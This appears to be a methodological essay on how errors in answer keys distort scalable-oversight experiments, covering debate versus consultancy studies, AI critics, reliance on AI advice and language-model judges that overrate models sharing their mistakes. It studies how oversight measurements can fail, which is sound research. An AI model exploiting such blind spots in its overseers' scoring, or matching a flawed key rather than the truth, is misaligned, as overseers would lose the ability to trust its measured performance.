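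The best of 103 models scored 62.5% on these pictures, and 51% of its marked errors fell on pictures without a correct accepted answer. Lenient scoring, which accepts the original answers and every category that the relabellers found in the picture, raised the model's score to 70.5%. By that standard, the model was right in only about a fifth of the cases marked wrong. Many of the other pictures without a correct accepted answer had no possible right answer, because about 13% of all the pictures showed nothing from any ImageNet category.

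Lenient scoring cannot lower a score. If the original label names an object that isn't in the picture, a model that repeats the label still gets the point. Strict scoring removes this credit by accepting only what the relabellers found and dropping pictures in which they found no ImageNet category. On the remaining pictures, the same model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. Strict scoring turned 26% of its marked errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors. Because the model had many more successes than errors, the two changes nearly cancelled out.

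Suppose researchers find every error in the key to a set of two-option questions. Lenient scoring accepts both answers on the miskeyed items, so every overseer gets those points and the score is *a* + *es*. Strict scoring accepts only the right answer and gives *a*, the overseer's true accuracy. Lenient scoring therefore overstates accuracy most for overseers who share the key's mistakes. The overseer in the first worked example scores 77.2% on the original key, 85.6% under lenient scoring and 84% under strict scoring.

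However, if the relabellers make mistakes in the new key, overseers still lose points for correct answers under strict scoring, but on different items. Guo compared two independent relabellings of ImageNet and found that they disagreed on 14% of pictures about whether the original label was right. Dropping unanswerable items also changes what the benchmark covers.

Lenient scoring is often fairer when a question is ambiguous. Chandra and colleagues discovered that two of their physics problems left a convention open, and accepted answers under each convention the models had used. With a strict key, they would have had to pick one convention arbitrarily.

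### Reliance on AI advice

Many studies of AI assistance ask whether people rely on it appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure this, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers need a key to decide which advice was correct. If the key is wrong about a two-option question, they put the person's response in the opposite category:

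| What the overseer did | Correct category | Category under a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Accepted wrong advice | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Rejected right advice | Unwarranted scepticism | Justified scepticism |
| Rejected wrong advice | Justified scepticism | Unwarranted scepticism |

These swaps don't cancel out. Suppose an AI gives 2,000 answers, of which 1,800 are right and 200 are wrong, and the key is wrong about 5% of each group. The overseer accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so the true rate of over-reliance is 40%. The key marks 280 answers as wrong, but only 190 of them are wrong and the other 90 are right. The overseer accepted 76 of the 190 and 81 of the 90. The measured rate of over-reliance is therefore 157/280, or 56%, and in more than half of the recorded cases the overseer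 had accepted a right answer.

Errors in the other direction are rarer here but may matter more for safety. The key marks six of the overseer's 120 rejections of wrong answers as unwarranted scepticism, and four of the overseer's 80 acceptances of wrong answers as appropriate reliance. These numbers would rise if the AI tended to make the same mistakes as the key. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports a real case of such reclassification. When students' readings of knee X-rays were rescored against a new panel's labels, 101 responses moved from over-reliance to appropriate reliance and 51 moved the other way.

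Recording people's answers before they see the advice doesn't solve the problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does this and counts over-reliance when someone abandons a correct answer for wrong advice. But if the key wrongly marks the AI's answer as correct, the same change is scored as the AI correcting a mistake, even though it misled the person.

### Critics that lose credit for true objections

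Some oversight protocols use an AI critic to point out flaws, and researchers count an objection as a false alarm if the answer key lists the work as sound. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had models check a mathematical proof repeatedly and reject it if any check reported an error. They then read a sample of the rejected proofs that human graders had marked correct.

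| Model | Rejections reviewed | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Eight of Gemini's ten apparent false alarms pointed to serious errors that the graders had missed. A developer who trained a critic to agree with those graders would teach it to miss such errors too. The samples are small, and Huang and colleagues were judging their own method. Whether a minor error should fail a proof depends on the grading standard, so GPT-5's nine minor cases don't clearly support either GPT-5 or the graders.

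An incomplete list of known flaws can cause the same trouble even if every entry is correct. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), AI judges flagged some answers that had avoided a false claim the experimenters were trying to induce. Human reviewers examined 25 of these apparent false alarms. In 22, the judge had found a different, real error. Two came from labelling mistakes, and one was unclear. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) reports a similar check on criticisms of scientific papers, in which 67 of 100 objections missing from the reference list were valid or plausibly valid. Most of the 67 were real limitations described in more detail than the list gave. Some scoring rules guarantee that certain correct findings are marked wrong. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts it as a false positive when a reviewer correctly finds a pre-existing defect.

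### Learning to match the key

Overseers who get feedback from the key can learn its mistakes. Suppose *e* is 0.05 and a perfect overseer sees the key's answer after each question. If they learned to reproduce all of the key's errors, their measured accuracy would rise from 95% to 100%, while their true accuracy would fall from 100% to 95%.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated answers to QuALITY questions and afterwards rated whether the key's answer was correct. They considered it ambiguous on 10% of questions and probably or certainly incorrect on another 3%. Counting the ambiguous cases as half right puts the ceiling on measured accuracy at about 92.5%. The ceiling may be higher, because people can sometimes tell which answer a question's author intended even when they think it is wrong, and the debaters may have guessed this way.

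Feedback does this kind of damage only where the key's errors follow a pattern, because nobody can learn to predict a random copying slip. A short experiment like the one from 2022, with perhaps one or two wrong labels in 100 questions, gives people little chance to learn such a pattern. Training exposes a model to far more labels. Land and Bikel found one reward model, a model that scores answers to train other models, that matched 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have included the benchmark's data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. The responses alone don't show which explanation is correct.

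### When the overseer is usually at fault

Most overseers in these experiments are much less accurate than a good key, and most of their marked errors are real. Suppose an overseer has a true accuracy of 70%, the key is wrong on 3% of 1,000 two-option questions, and their errors are independent. The overseer is right on 21 of the 30 questions that the key gets wrong, and makes 291 mistakes on the other 970. Of the resulting 312 marked errors, only 21, or 7%, are mistakes in the key. An overseer who appealed against every marked error would lose about 14 appeals out of 15. Qwen3-30B, the weakest critic in the proof study, did no better, since only one of the 20 proofs in its disputed rejections had a critical error.

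The overseer is more likely to be right in a disagreement when the key is poor. On MMLU's virology questions, where the key is wrong on 33 of 100, the same 70%-accurate overseer would be right in about 46% of disagreements and the key in 40%, and both would be wrong in the rest. These figures assume that errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options.

It also matters which models disagree with the key. When Land and Bikel ranked questions by how many of their 114 models rejected the key's answer, 73.5% of the top 200 had wrong labels. Counting only the ten strongest models raised the share to 91.5%.

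## How key error shrinks the measured difference between protocols

Most oversight experiments compare protocols, for example to find out whether debate beats consultancy and by how much. Errors in the key usually make the difference look smaller than it is. Overseers using the better protocol give more right answers, so they lose credit for more right answers where the key is wrong.

### The size of the loss

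Suppose two protocols have true accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, and researchers score both against the same two-option key. If errors are independent, each measured accuracy is *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*), and subtracting one from the other gives

*m*₁ − *m*₂ = (*a*₁ − *a*₂)(1 − 2*e*).

When 10% of the answer key is wrong, a true gap of 10 points between two protocols appears as 8. The gap shrinks by 20%, twice the error rate, because the better protocol's lead counts against it on the miskeyed items instead of for it.

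With *k* options, and wrong answers that fall evenly on the wrong options, the earlier formula gives

*m*₁ − *m*₂ = (*a*₁ − *a*₂)[1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1)].

The measured difference shrinks less here because an overseer's wrong answer matches the key's wrong answer less often, so the worse protocol gets less undeserved credit.

| Key error rate | Share of the gap left, two options | Share left, four options | Items needed, two options (perfect key = 1) |
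|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 98% | 99% | 1.04 |
| 5% | 90% | 93% | 1.23 |
| 10% | 80% | 87% | 1.56 |
| 20% | 60% | 73% | 2.78 |
| 33% | 34% | 56% | 8.65 |

The last row gives the error rate of MMLU's virology questions. These questions have four options, so a comparison using them would show a little over half of the true gap.

Independent errors in the answer key make a real difference between two protocols harder to detect, but they can make equally good protocols look different only by chance.

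### Why more items don't remove the bias

The number of items needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so a gap half as large takes four times as many items. A key error rate of *e* therefore multiplies the required sample by about 1/(1 − 2*e*)², which is 1.56 when *e* is 0.10.

This figure is nearly exact when both protocols answer the same two-option questions. The comparison then depends on the questions where the protocols give different answers. The key doesn't affect which questions those are, so an error in it changes only which protocol gets the point.

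If each protocol has its own questions, key errors increase the number of items needed by more when overseers are accurate, because the errors also make their scores more variable. Suppose the true accuracies are 84% and 74%, and an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The experimenter needs about 257 items per protocol with a perfect key and 478 when *e* is 0.10, or 1.86 times as many.

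A larger sample makes the gap detectable but leaves the estimate biased. In the same example, the measured gap centres on 8 points, while the true gap is 10. A typical 95% interval runs from 4.1 to 11.9 with 1,000 items per protocol, which includes the true gap, and from 6.8 to 9.2 with 10,000 items, which excludes it.

### Human debate against consultancy

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read. The debaters and consultants were people who had the story and could quote short passages from it. Each consultant defended an answer chosen at random, which was right half the time. In both protocols, the judge could question the experts and decided when to stop. Judges matched the key in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04).

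The questions came from QuALITY-HARD, the part of the dataset where most readers given only 45 seconds missed the key's answer. The experimenters kept only the questions where every reader with unlimited time chose that answer. This unanimity requirement should remove most slips in the key, since careful readers are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer by accident. It is a weaker check on the 59% of questions that had only three untimed readers, and it can't remove a mistake that all of them shared with the question's writer. The 45-second rule can favor questions with wrong keys, because a quick reader who picks the right answer to such a question is counted as missing it.

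Debaters rated the key on a five-point scale, but Michael and colleagues used these ratings only to estimate the 92.5% ceiling mentioned earlier. In their robustness checks, they tested whether particular stories, questions or judges could explain the result, and the difference remained significant after they allowed for the judges' differing skill (*p* = 0.0487). These checks did not include recalculating the difference without the questions that debaters had rated as wrong or disputable.

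Inverting the formula gives the true accuracies that would produce the published scores:

| Assumed key error rate | Debate | Consultancy | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 84.0% | 74.0% | 10.0 points |
| 5% | 87.8% | 76.7% | 11.1 points |
| 10% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 12.5 points |

These figures assume that the key is wrong equally often in both protocols, that the other option is right whenever the key is wrong, and that judges err independently of the key. The correction is small compared with the sampling error. A rough 95% interval around the measured gap runs from about zero to 20 points. Correcting for the key scales the estimate and this interval by the same factor, so it adds no evidence that debate is better.

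The judges' errors were probably not independent of errors in the key. Their task was to identify the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and everyone knew how the questions had been made, so a judge who did this well would sometimes match a wrong key on purpose. The researchers also looked for the cause of each mistaken verdict. They attributed about 3 of the 24 mistakes in debates and 1 of the 25 in consultancies to a bad question, meaning one with a false premise or a plainly wrong answer. With independent errors and *e* at 0.10, the key would have caused about 14 of the mistakes in debates and 8 of those in consultancies. Even at 0.05, it would have caused about 7 and 4. Either less than 5% of the key was wrong or judges reproduced many of its errors, and in both cases 12.5 points is probably too high.

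A later experiment with QuALITY questions supports the same conclusion. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported 88% accuracy for human judges of AI debates and 78% for consultancy. If 10% of that key were wrong and its errors were independent of the judges' errors, non-experts judging debates would have been right 97.5% of the time, which is hard to believe.

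Key error also weakens null results. When GPT-4 argued in the 2023 study, judges scored 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies. The interval around that difference runs from roughly 15 points in favour of consultancy to 10 in favour of debate. If *e* is 0.10, the interval widens to 18 and 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a true advantage for debate as large as the one found with human debaters.

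### Newer comparisons and their keys

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) scored human judges' verdicts on COVID-19 claims against what it describes as "factual ground truth". The verdicts matched it 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy, a gap of 10.1 points. If 5% of the ground truth were wrong and errors were independent, the true gap would be 11.2 points.

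In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. Key error shrinks an improvement over earlier answers by the same factor as a difference between protocols, because both are differences between two accuracies. But this key is unusually vulnerable to errors that occur together. Its 100 pairs of statements cover ten topics, and within each topic every false statement fits one false general view, such as the view that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. If the researchers were wrong about which general view of a topic was false, up to ten pairs would be miskeyed at once. Scattered errors tend to affect both protocols in similar proportions, but a miskeyed topic could greatly distort the comparison if the protocols happened to differ on it.

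*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a protocol in which two expert models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. Weaker judge models matched the key on 62.1% of questions under the new protocol and 49.2% under debate. The questions came from three difficult benchmarks, and the comparison included only the 620 cases where the experts initially disagreed and exactly one of them matched the key.

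This selection changes the key's error rate in two opposite ways. It removes easy questions on which both experts agree with a correct key, which raises the proportion of hard and possibly faulty ones. But it also removes questions on which both experts are right and the key is wrong. A published error rate for the whole benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the rate among the selected questions. Jiang and colleagues concede that a natural disagreement may not have a well-defined right answer.

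The study's explanation of the result also depends on the key. Judges almost always accepted an answer the experts had converged on, so the outcome depended on whether that answer was right. The study calls convergence on the right answer a "truth consensus" and convergence on a wrong one an "agreement trap". If the key reverses which of the two experts' answers is correct, a truth consensus is counted as an agreement trap, and vice versa.

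Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, took the most care with the answer key. They considered most available benchmarks too easy or too noisily labelled, so they chose programming problems and visual puzzles whose solutions a program can check. They also gave every protocol the same tasks. Adding a critic to a model that defended its own solution improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no detectable effect in the other two. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions, and key error does not shrink differences in it by a factor of exactly 1 − 2*e*. They interpreted the two null results as ruling out improvements of more than about 3 to 5 points. That limit applies to measured scores, so the limit on the true improvement would be somewhat higher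 if the checking programs made mistakes.

### Scoring the advocates instead of the judge

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to compare, because a judge who believes whatever an AI says will score well as long as the AI is usually truthful, even though the judge provides no oversight. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood.

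To calculate this agent score difference, researchers run the protocol twice on each question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability *p*ₜ. In the other it argues for the false answer, which the judge gives a probability *p*ᶠ. The score is

log *p*ₜ − log *p*ᶠ.

If the judge believes the truthful advocate with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The score is zero if the judge believes both advocates equally.

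A wrong key swaps the two roles. The experimenters record the liar as truthful and the truthful advocate as a liar, so a score of 0.29 becomes −0.29. If advocates would have done equally well on the correctly keyed and miskeyed questions, the average is

(1 − *e*) × true score − *e* × true score = (1 − 2*e*) × true score.

The difference between two protocols' scores shrinks by the same factor. In their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the score without logarithms, which simplifies to twice the difference between *p*ₜ and *p*ᶠ and changes sign in the same way. Debate scored up to 1.42, a judge with no help 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. If *e* were 0.05, debate's lead over the unaided judge would be 0.21 instead of the measured 0.19.

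The swap happens only if the answer that the key rejects is right. The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, for which a language model had invented plausible-looking wrong answers. If the key is wrong on one of these problems, the invented answer is probably wrong too, so neither advocate is truthful. If the judge has no overall preference between the two false answers, such a problem contributes nothing to the average, and the factor is closer to 1 − *e*. The same could apply to the 2023 debate study, which reduced four-option questions to the key's answer and the most tempting alternative. When the key was wrong, the right answer may have been one of the two discarded options.

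### When the simple factor fails

How much the measured gap shrinks depends on the key's error rate on the questions where the protocols perform differently, but the factor 1 − 2*e* uses the key's average error rate. Suppose two protocols do equally well on 800 easy questions, and their accuracies on 200 hard ones are 80% and 50%. The true gap over all 1,000 questions is 6 percentage points. The key is wrong on 5% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, or 10% overall.

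On the hard questions, the true gap of 30 points is measured as 12. Over the whole set, the measured gap is 2.4 points, half of the 4.8 that the average error rate would predict. A researcher who divided it by 0.8 to correct for that error rate would report 3 points, half of the true 6. If all 100 errors were on the easy questions, the measured gap would be the correct 6 points, and the same correction would inflate it to 7.5.

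Oversight experiments are prone to the first of these problems because they deliberately use questions that are hard to judge. Experts are more likely to make mistakes on such questions, and assistance is more likely to help.

Key error can also create a gap when the protocols are tested on different questions. Two protocols that are both 85% accurate would score 82.9% and 79.4% if the key were wrong on 3% of one protocol's questions and 8% of the other's. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy protocol only in June, and the two protocols did not cover the same questions. The unanimity filter probably kept the error rates close, but comparing the debaters' ratings across the two sets of questions would have checked this directly. Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing only tasks that had been completed under every protocol.

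### Does the noise affect every protocol equally?

A common defence of an imperfect key is that its errors affect every arm of the experiment equally, so the comparison remains fair. Using the same questions does ensure that *e* is the same for each protocol. It does not ensure that overseers respond to the wrong entries in the same way. Without assuming independence, the measured gap on two-option questions is

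*m*₁ − *m*₂ = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) + 2*e*(*s*₁ − *s*₂),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of the key's errors that each protocol's overseers reproduce. If errors are independent of the key under both protocols, the gap keeps its sign and only shrinks. If one protocol leads overseers to reproduce more of the key's errors, it gains points for doing so, and a large enough difference can reverse the ranking.

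Elasky and colleagues give a reason to expect such a difference. They used language models to audit BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and flagged problems in 646. One task asks for a series with an entry for each day in a range, including the first and last. For 1 to 10 January that means ten entries, but the test accepts only nine. They argue that faults like this hurt debate more than consultancy, because a critic can truthfully object that sound code will fail the test.

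However, debate's score could rise or fall. If the critic persuades the judge to reject the sound code, the judge is wrong but agrees with the test and gains a point. If the judge accepts the code despite the objection, the judge is right but loses a point.

The same researchers have given two explanations for an earlier failure of debate on these tasks. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate had done worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In one condition, judges endorsed 90% of the wrong solutions after a debate and 39% after consultancy. At first, they blamed judges who were too easily convinced when both debaters were wrong. In the later paper, they attribute the high rate of false endorsements to faulty specifications and tests.

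Both explanations have some support. The 90% figure came from a version of BigCodeBench that they had already repaired, which favours the first. But they had found only 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous specifications, far fewer problems than the later audit flagged, so faults probably remained. The first repair alone had raised judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 points. If the judge's errors are independent of the key's, correcting a key with error rate *e* raises the measured accuracy of a judge whose true accuracy is *a* by *e*(2*a* − 1), which is never more than *e*. A gain of 20 points would therefore require at least a fifth of the original key's verdicts to be wrong. Broken tests affected only 15% of tasks, so ambiguous specifications must have caused some of the wrong verdicts, unless the clearer wording also made the solutions easier to judge. Scoring both protocols' existing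 verdicts against successive versions of the tests would show how much of debate's deficit came from the key.

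## When the key and the overseer make the same mistakes

Errors in the answer key usually lower a good overseer's score, but they raise the score of an overseer who shares more than half of them. This follows from *m* = *a* + *e*(2*s* − 1), where *m* is the measured score, *a* is the overseer's true accuracy, *e* is the key's error rate, and *s* is the share of the key's errors that the overseer also makes. If two protocols differ enough in *s*, the less accurate one can get the higher score.

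### A reversed ranking

Suppose researchers test two protocols on the same 1,000 two-option questions, and the answer key is wrong on 100 of them. Overseers using protocol A answer 90% of the questions correctly and repeat 10 of the key's 100 errors. Overseers using protocol B answer 86% correctly and repeat 60 of the errors.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overseer right, key right | 810 | 820 |
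| Overseer wrong, key wrong | 10 | 60 |
| **Agreement with the key** | **820** | **880** |
| Overseer right, key wrong | 90 | 40 |
| **Answers that are truly right** | **900** | **860** |

Protocol B scores 88% against the answer key and protocol A scores 82%, although A is four points more accurate. Testing more questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Under the general formula for the measured gap, the ranking reverses if the worse protocol's *s* exceeds the better one's by more than the true lead divided by 2*e*. Here the threshold is 0.04/0.20, or 0.2, and the actual difference is 0.5. Since two values of *s* can differ by at most 1, key error can't reverse a true lead of more than 2*e*. If 1.42% of a key is wrong, as Gema and colleagues estimate for MMLU, key error can reverse only leads of less than about 2.8 points.

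When questions have more than two options, an overseer's score is too high if, on the miskeyed questions, they choose the key's wrong answer more often than the correct one.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Some questions are hard for everyone, so the key and the overseer tend to err on the same ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions are easy and 200 are hard. The key is wrong on 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones, and the overseer errs on 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the overseer will be wrong on about 33% of the 100 miskeyed questions, compared with 12% of all questions. Difficulty alone will rarely raise *s* above one half, though, because an overseer guessing between two answers is right half the time. *s* will go higher only if something draws the overseer towards the key's wrong answer.

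The answer key and the overseer can make the same mistakes when they draw on a common source of information. People may have learned from the same textbook, and models may have trained on the same data. Land and Bikel found that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reappear in later benchmarks built from them. A model that learned a wrong answer from the original dataset could get credit for repeating it on the later benchmark.

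An assistant may also have been trained on the key's labels, or on others produced in the same way. The document classifiers that reproduced most of the errors in RVL-CDIP had been trained this way. Such an assistant may repeat the key's mistakes in its advice to anyone who consults it.

A model that helps to write the key can also shift the key towards its own answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels as the key, the model's F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. The tasks were subjective, so part of this shift may be on questions with no single right answer. But any overseer who relied on the same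 model would also score too well against such a key.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, guarded against shared mistakes by showing annotators the model's output only after they had made their own judgments. An expert later reviewed a subset chosen for disagreements between the annotators and the model. In several cases the model had found something the annotators had missed, but the comparison could not uncover mistakes that both had made.

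Finally, an overseer can pick up an assistant's mistakes by deferring to it. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, a language model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. After talking with the model, participants raised the average probability they gave its answer from 53% to 81%. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though by less. The average shift would lead someone who began undecided to give the model's answer a probability of about 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. Participants' final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's direct answer.

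Deferring to the assistant can produce a high *s* even if the overseer's own judgment is unrelated to the key's. Suppose an assistant repeats 80% of the key's errors. The overseer accepts its answer 70% of the time and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is wrong on 15% of the miskeyed questions. Then *s* is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.15, or about 0.6, the value for protocol B.

Protocols can differ in how much deference they encourage. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer than other participants did, and were more accurate when the model was wrong. If the key had contained the model's mistakes, this improvement would have lowered their measured accuracy.

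### Students reading knee X-rays

In the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, an AI classifier appeared to help students when their answers were scored against one key, but not clearly when they were scored against another. The researchers asked 51 Hungarian high-school students without medical training to judge whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Every student did this once alone and once with the classifier, 28 days apart, and about half started with the classifier. In the assisted session, students gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's answer and a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, and then gave a final answer.

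The X-rays came from a public repository, and the classifier had trained on other X-rays with the repository's labels. The researchers wanted the classifier to be credible but fallible, so they chose a set of 50 X-rays on which it matched 35 of the repository's labels.

Doctors grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4. The study treated grade 0 as negative, grade 1 as indeterminate and grades 2 to 4 as positive. The repository's labels were negative for 25 of the X-rays, positive for 25 and indeterminate for none. A radiologist and two radiologists in training graded the images without seeing those labels or anyone else's answers, and settled disagreements at a meeting. They graded 23 images as indeterminate and changed five from negative to positive.

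Assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% under the repository's labels. Under the panel's labels, it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8% on the 27 determinate images, which was not a significant improvement. The table gives odds ratios, the factors by which assistance multiplied the odds of matching the key.

| Key | Images scored | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
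| Panel | 27 determinate | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Repository | The same 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Repository | 23 indeterminate | 1.37 | <0.001 |
| Panel, indeterminate counted as negative | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, indeterminate counted as positive | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The first two rows differ mainly because they cover different images. On the 27 determinate images, the repository's labels also show a small, non-significant benefit from assistance. Most of the original gain came from the 23 images that the panel could not label. For those images, seeing the classifier's answer changed 116 responses to match the repository's labels and 26 to contradict them. The last two rows test the effect of relabelling more directly because they keep all 50 images. Assistance did not help significantly in either row.

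The result on the 27 images is weak evidence against a benefit. Its 95% interval runs from 0.93 to 1.45, which includes the 1.23 measured under the repository's labels, and another test of the same data showed an improvement (*p* = 0.037). The set also had 21 positive images and only six negative ones, so a student who always answered "positive" would have scored 78%. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal weight, rose from 76.4% to 81.0%, nearly as large a gain as under the repository's labels, but this estimate is also imprecise because there were so few negative images.

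The panel's grades are not clearly the better key either. Before the panel's discussion, agreement among its members had a kappa of 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the simpler classification, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The members also gave higher grades than the repository on average, so they may just have had a lower threshold for seeing disease. Baltay and colleagues conclude that their findings depended on which of the two expert-made keys they used, and don't claim that the new key corrected the old one.

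The researchers also considered whether the classifier had learned from the repository to miss disease, and found no evidence of this in these images. The classifier matched the repository on 17 of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with the repository (61%), and on 18 of the other 22 (82%). A shared bias would have produced the opposite pattern. However, the researchers had fixed the balance of the classifier's errors when they chose the images, so the set could not be used to tell which errors the classifier naturally tends to make.

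If the panel was right about the five images it changed from negative to positive, 103 of the students' 255 assisted responses to them repeated the repository's mistake. These published counts give a rough *s* of 0.40 for those images. Before the students saw the classifier's answer, 96 responses had made the same mistake. The advice therefore added only seven shared errors, too few to explain much of the apparent benefit. On the 23 indeterminate images, the classifier matched the repository 15 times, so students who followed it tended to gain points whether or not those labels were defensible.

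The choice of key also affected the association between students' extraversion and their accuracy. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate under the repository's labels, but the association changed direction and was no longer significant under the panel's. Baltay and colleagues treat this as a sign that such results are fragile in a small sample.

### Professionals scoring sleep recordings

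Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, found a sharper contrast between two keys. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, brief interruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity, in about three hours of sleep from each of two patients. They then reviewed their marks with an AI system's suggestions.

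The first key was the labels from routine clinical practice, where a single clinician had scored each recording. The AI had trained on labels of this kind. The second key was a consensus of the clinical labels and the eight scorers' unaided marks, with more weight given to scorers who appeared more reliable. The table gives F1, which combines the share of marks that are correct with the share of arousals found.

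| | Clinical labels | Consensus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scorers after reviewing AI suggestions | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| *p*, scorers with AI against scorers alone | 0.012 | 0.92 |

Both columns are based on the same marks, and the counts explain why they differ. The average scorer marked 107 arousals alone and 154 after the review. The 47 extra marks added about 30 matches with the clinical labels but only 13 with the consensus. In these recordings, the clinical labels contained 160 arousals, the consensus contained 76, and the AI suggested 210. The AI's suggestions led the scorers to mark more events, which brought them closer to the clinical labels.

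This doesn't establish that the clinical labels were wrong. The scorers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of about 0.11. Against the consensus, the clinical labels scored 0.56, about the same as the average participant. The consensus also favours the scorers' unaided performance because it includes their unaided marks. The AI's developers had tuned it to miss few arousals, which made false alarms more likely. With a stricter threshold, the AI would have scored 0.59 against the consensus.

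Kraft and colleagues interpret the gain under the clinical labels as scorers moving towards a particular standard. That is useful to a clinic that wants all its staff to score the same way, but it is much weaker evidence that the AI helped the scorers recognise arousals.

### Models that share a judge's mistakes

Researchers often use a language model to judge other models' answers. The judge's judgments then serve as the answer key, so its mistakes become errors in the key. If models tend to make the same mistakes, the key will overrate the models that share the judge's.

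In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency on two public leaderboards. On one, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, which covered 349 models and used questions that usually had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models.

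Errors in the benchmark's key may account for part of the trend with accuracy. When the key is wrong and two models are both right, the comparison counts them as making the same mistake. Suppose the key is wrong on 1.42% of four-option questions, and two models err independently and choose evenly among the wrong options. They will appear to agree on 35% of their joint errors if both are 60% accurate, 39% if both are 75% accurate, and 64% if both are 90% accurate. Key error could therefore make the strongest models look much more alike than they are, but it probably can't explain an average agreement of 60% across models of widely varying ability.

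Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each provider as a judge, scoring the other models against its answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underrated models more accurate than itself. If errors were independent, a judge would underrate every model that did better than guessing, so the overrating is evidence of shared mistakes. A stronger model loses points because it is often right on questions that the judge gets wrong. An overseer more accurate than the model that wrote the key would lose points for the same reason.

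In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report results in which a judge appeared to rank two models in the wrong order. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. The comparison is imperfect because the change in format may affect the two models differently.

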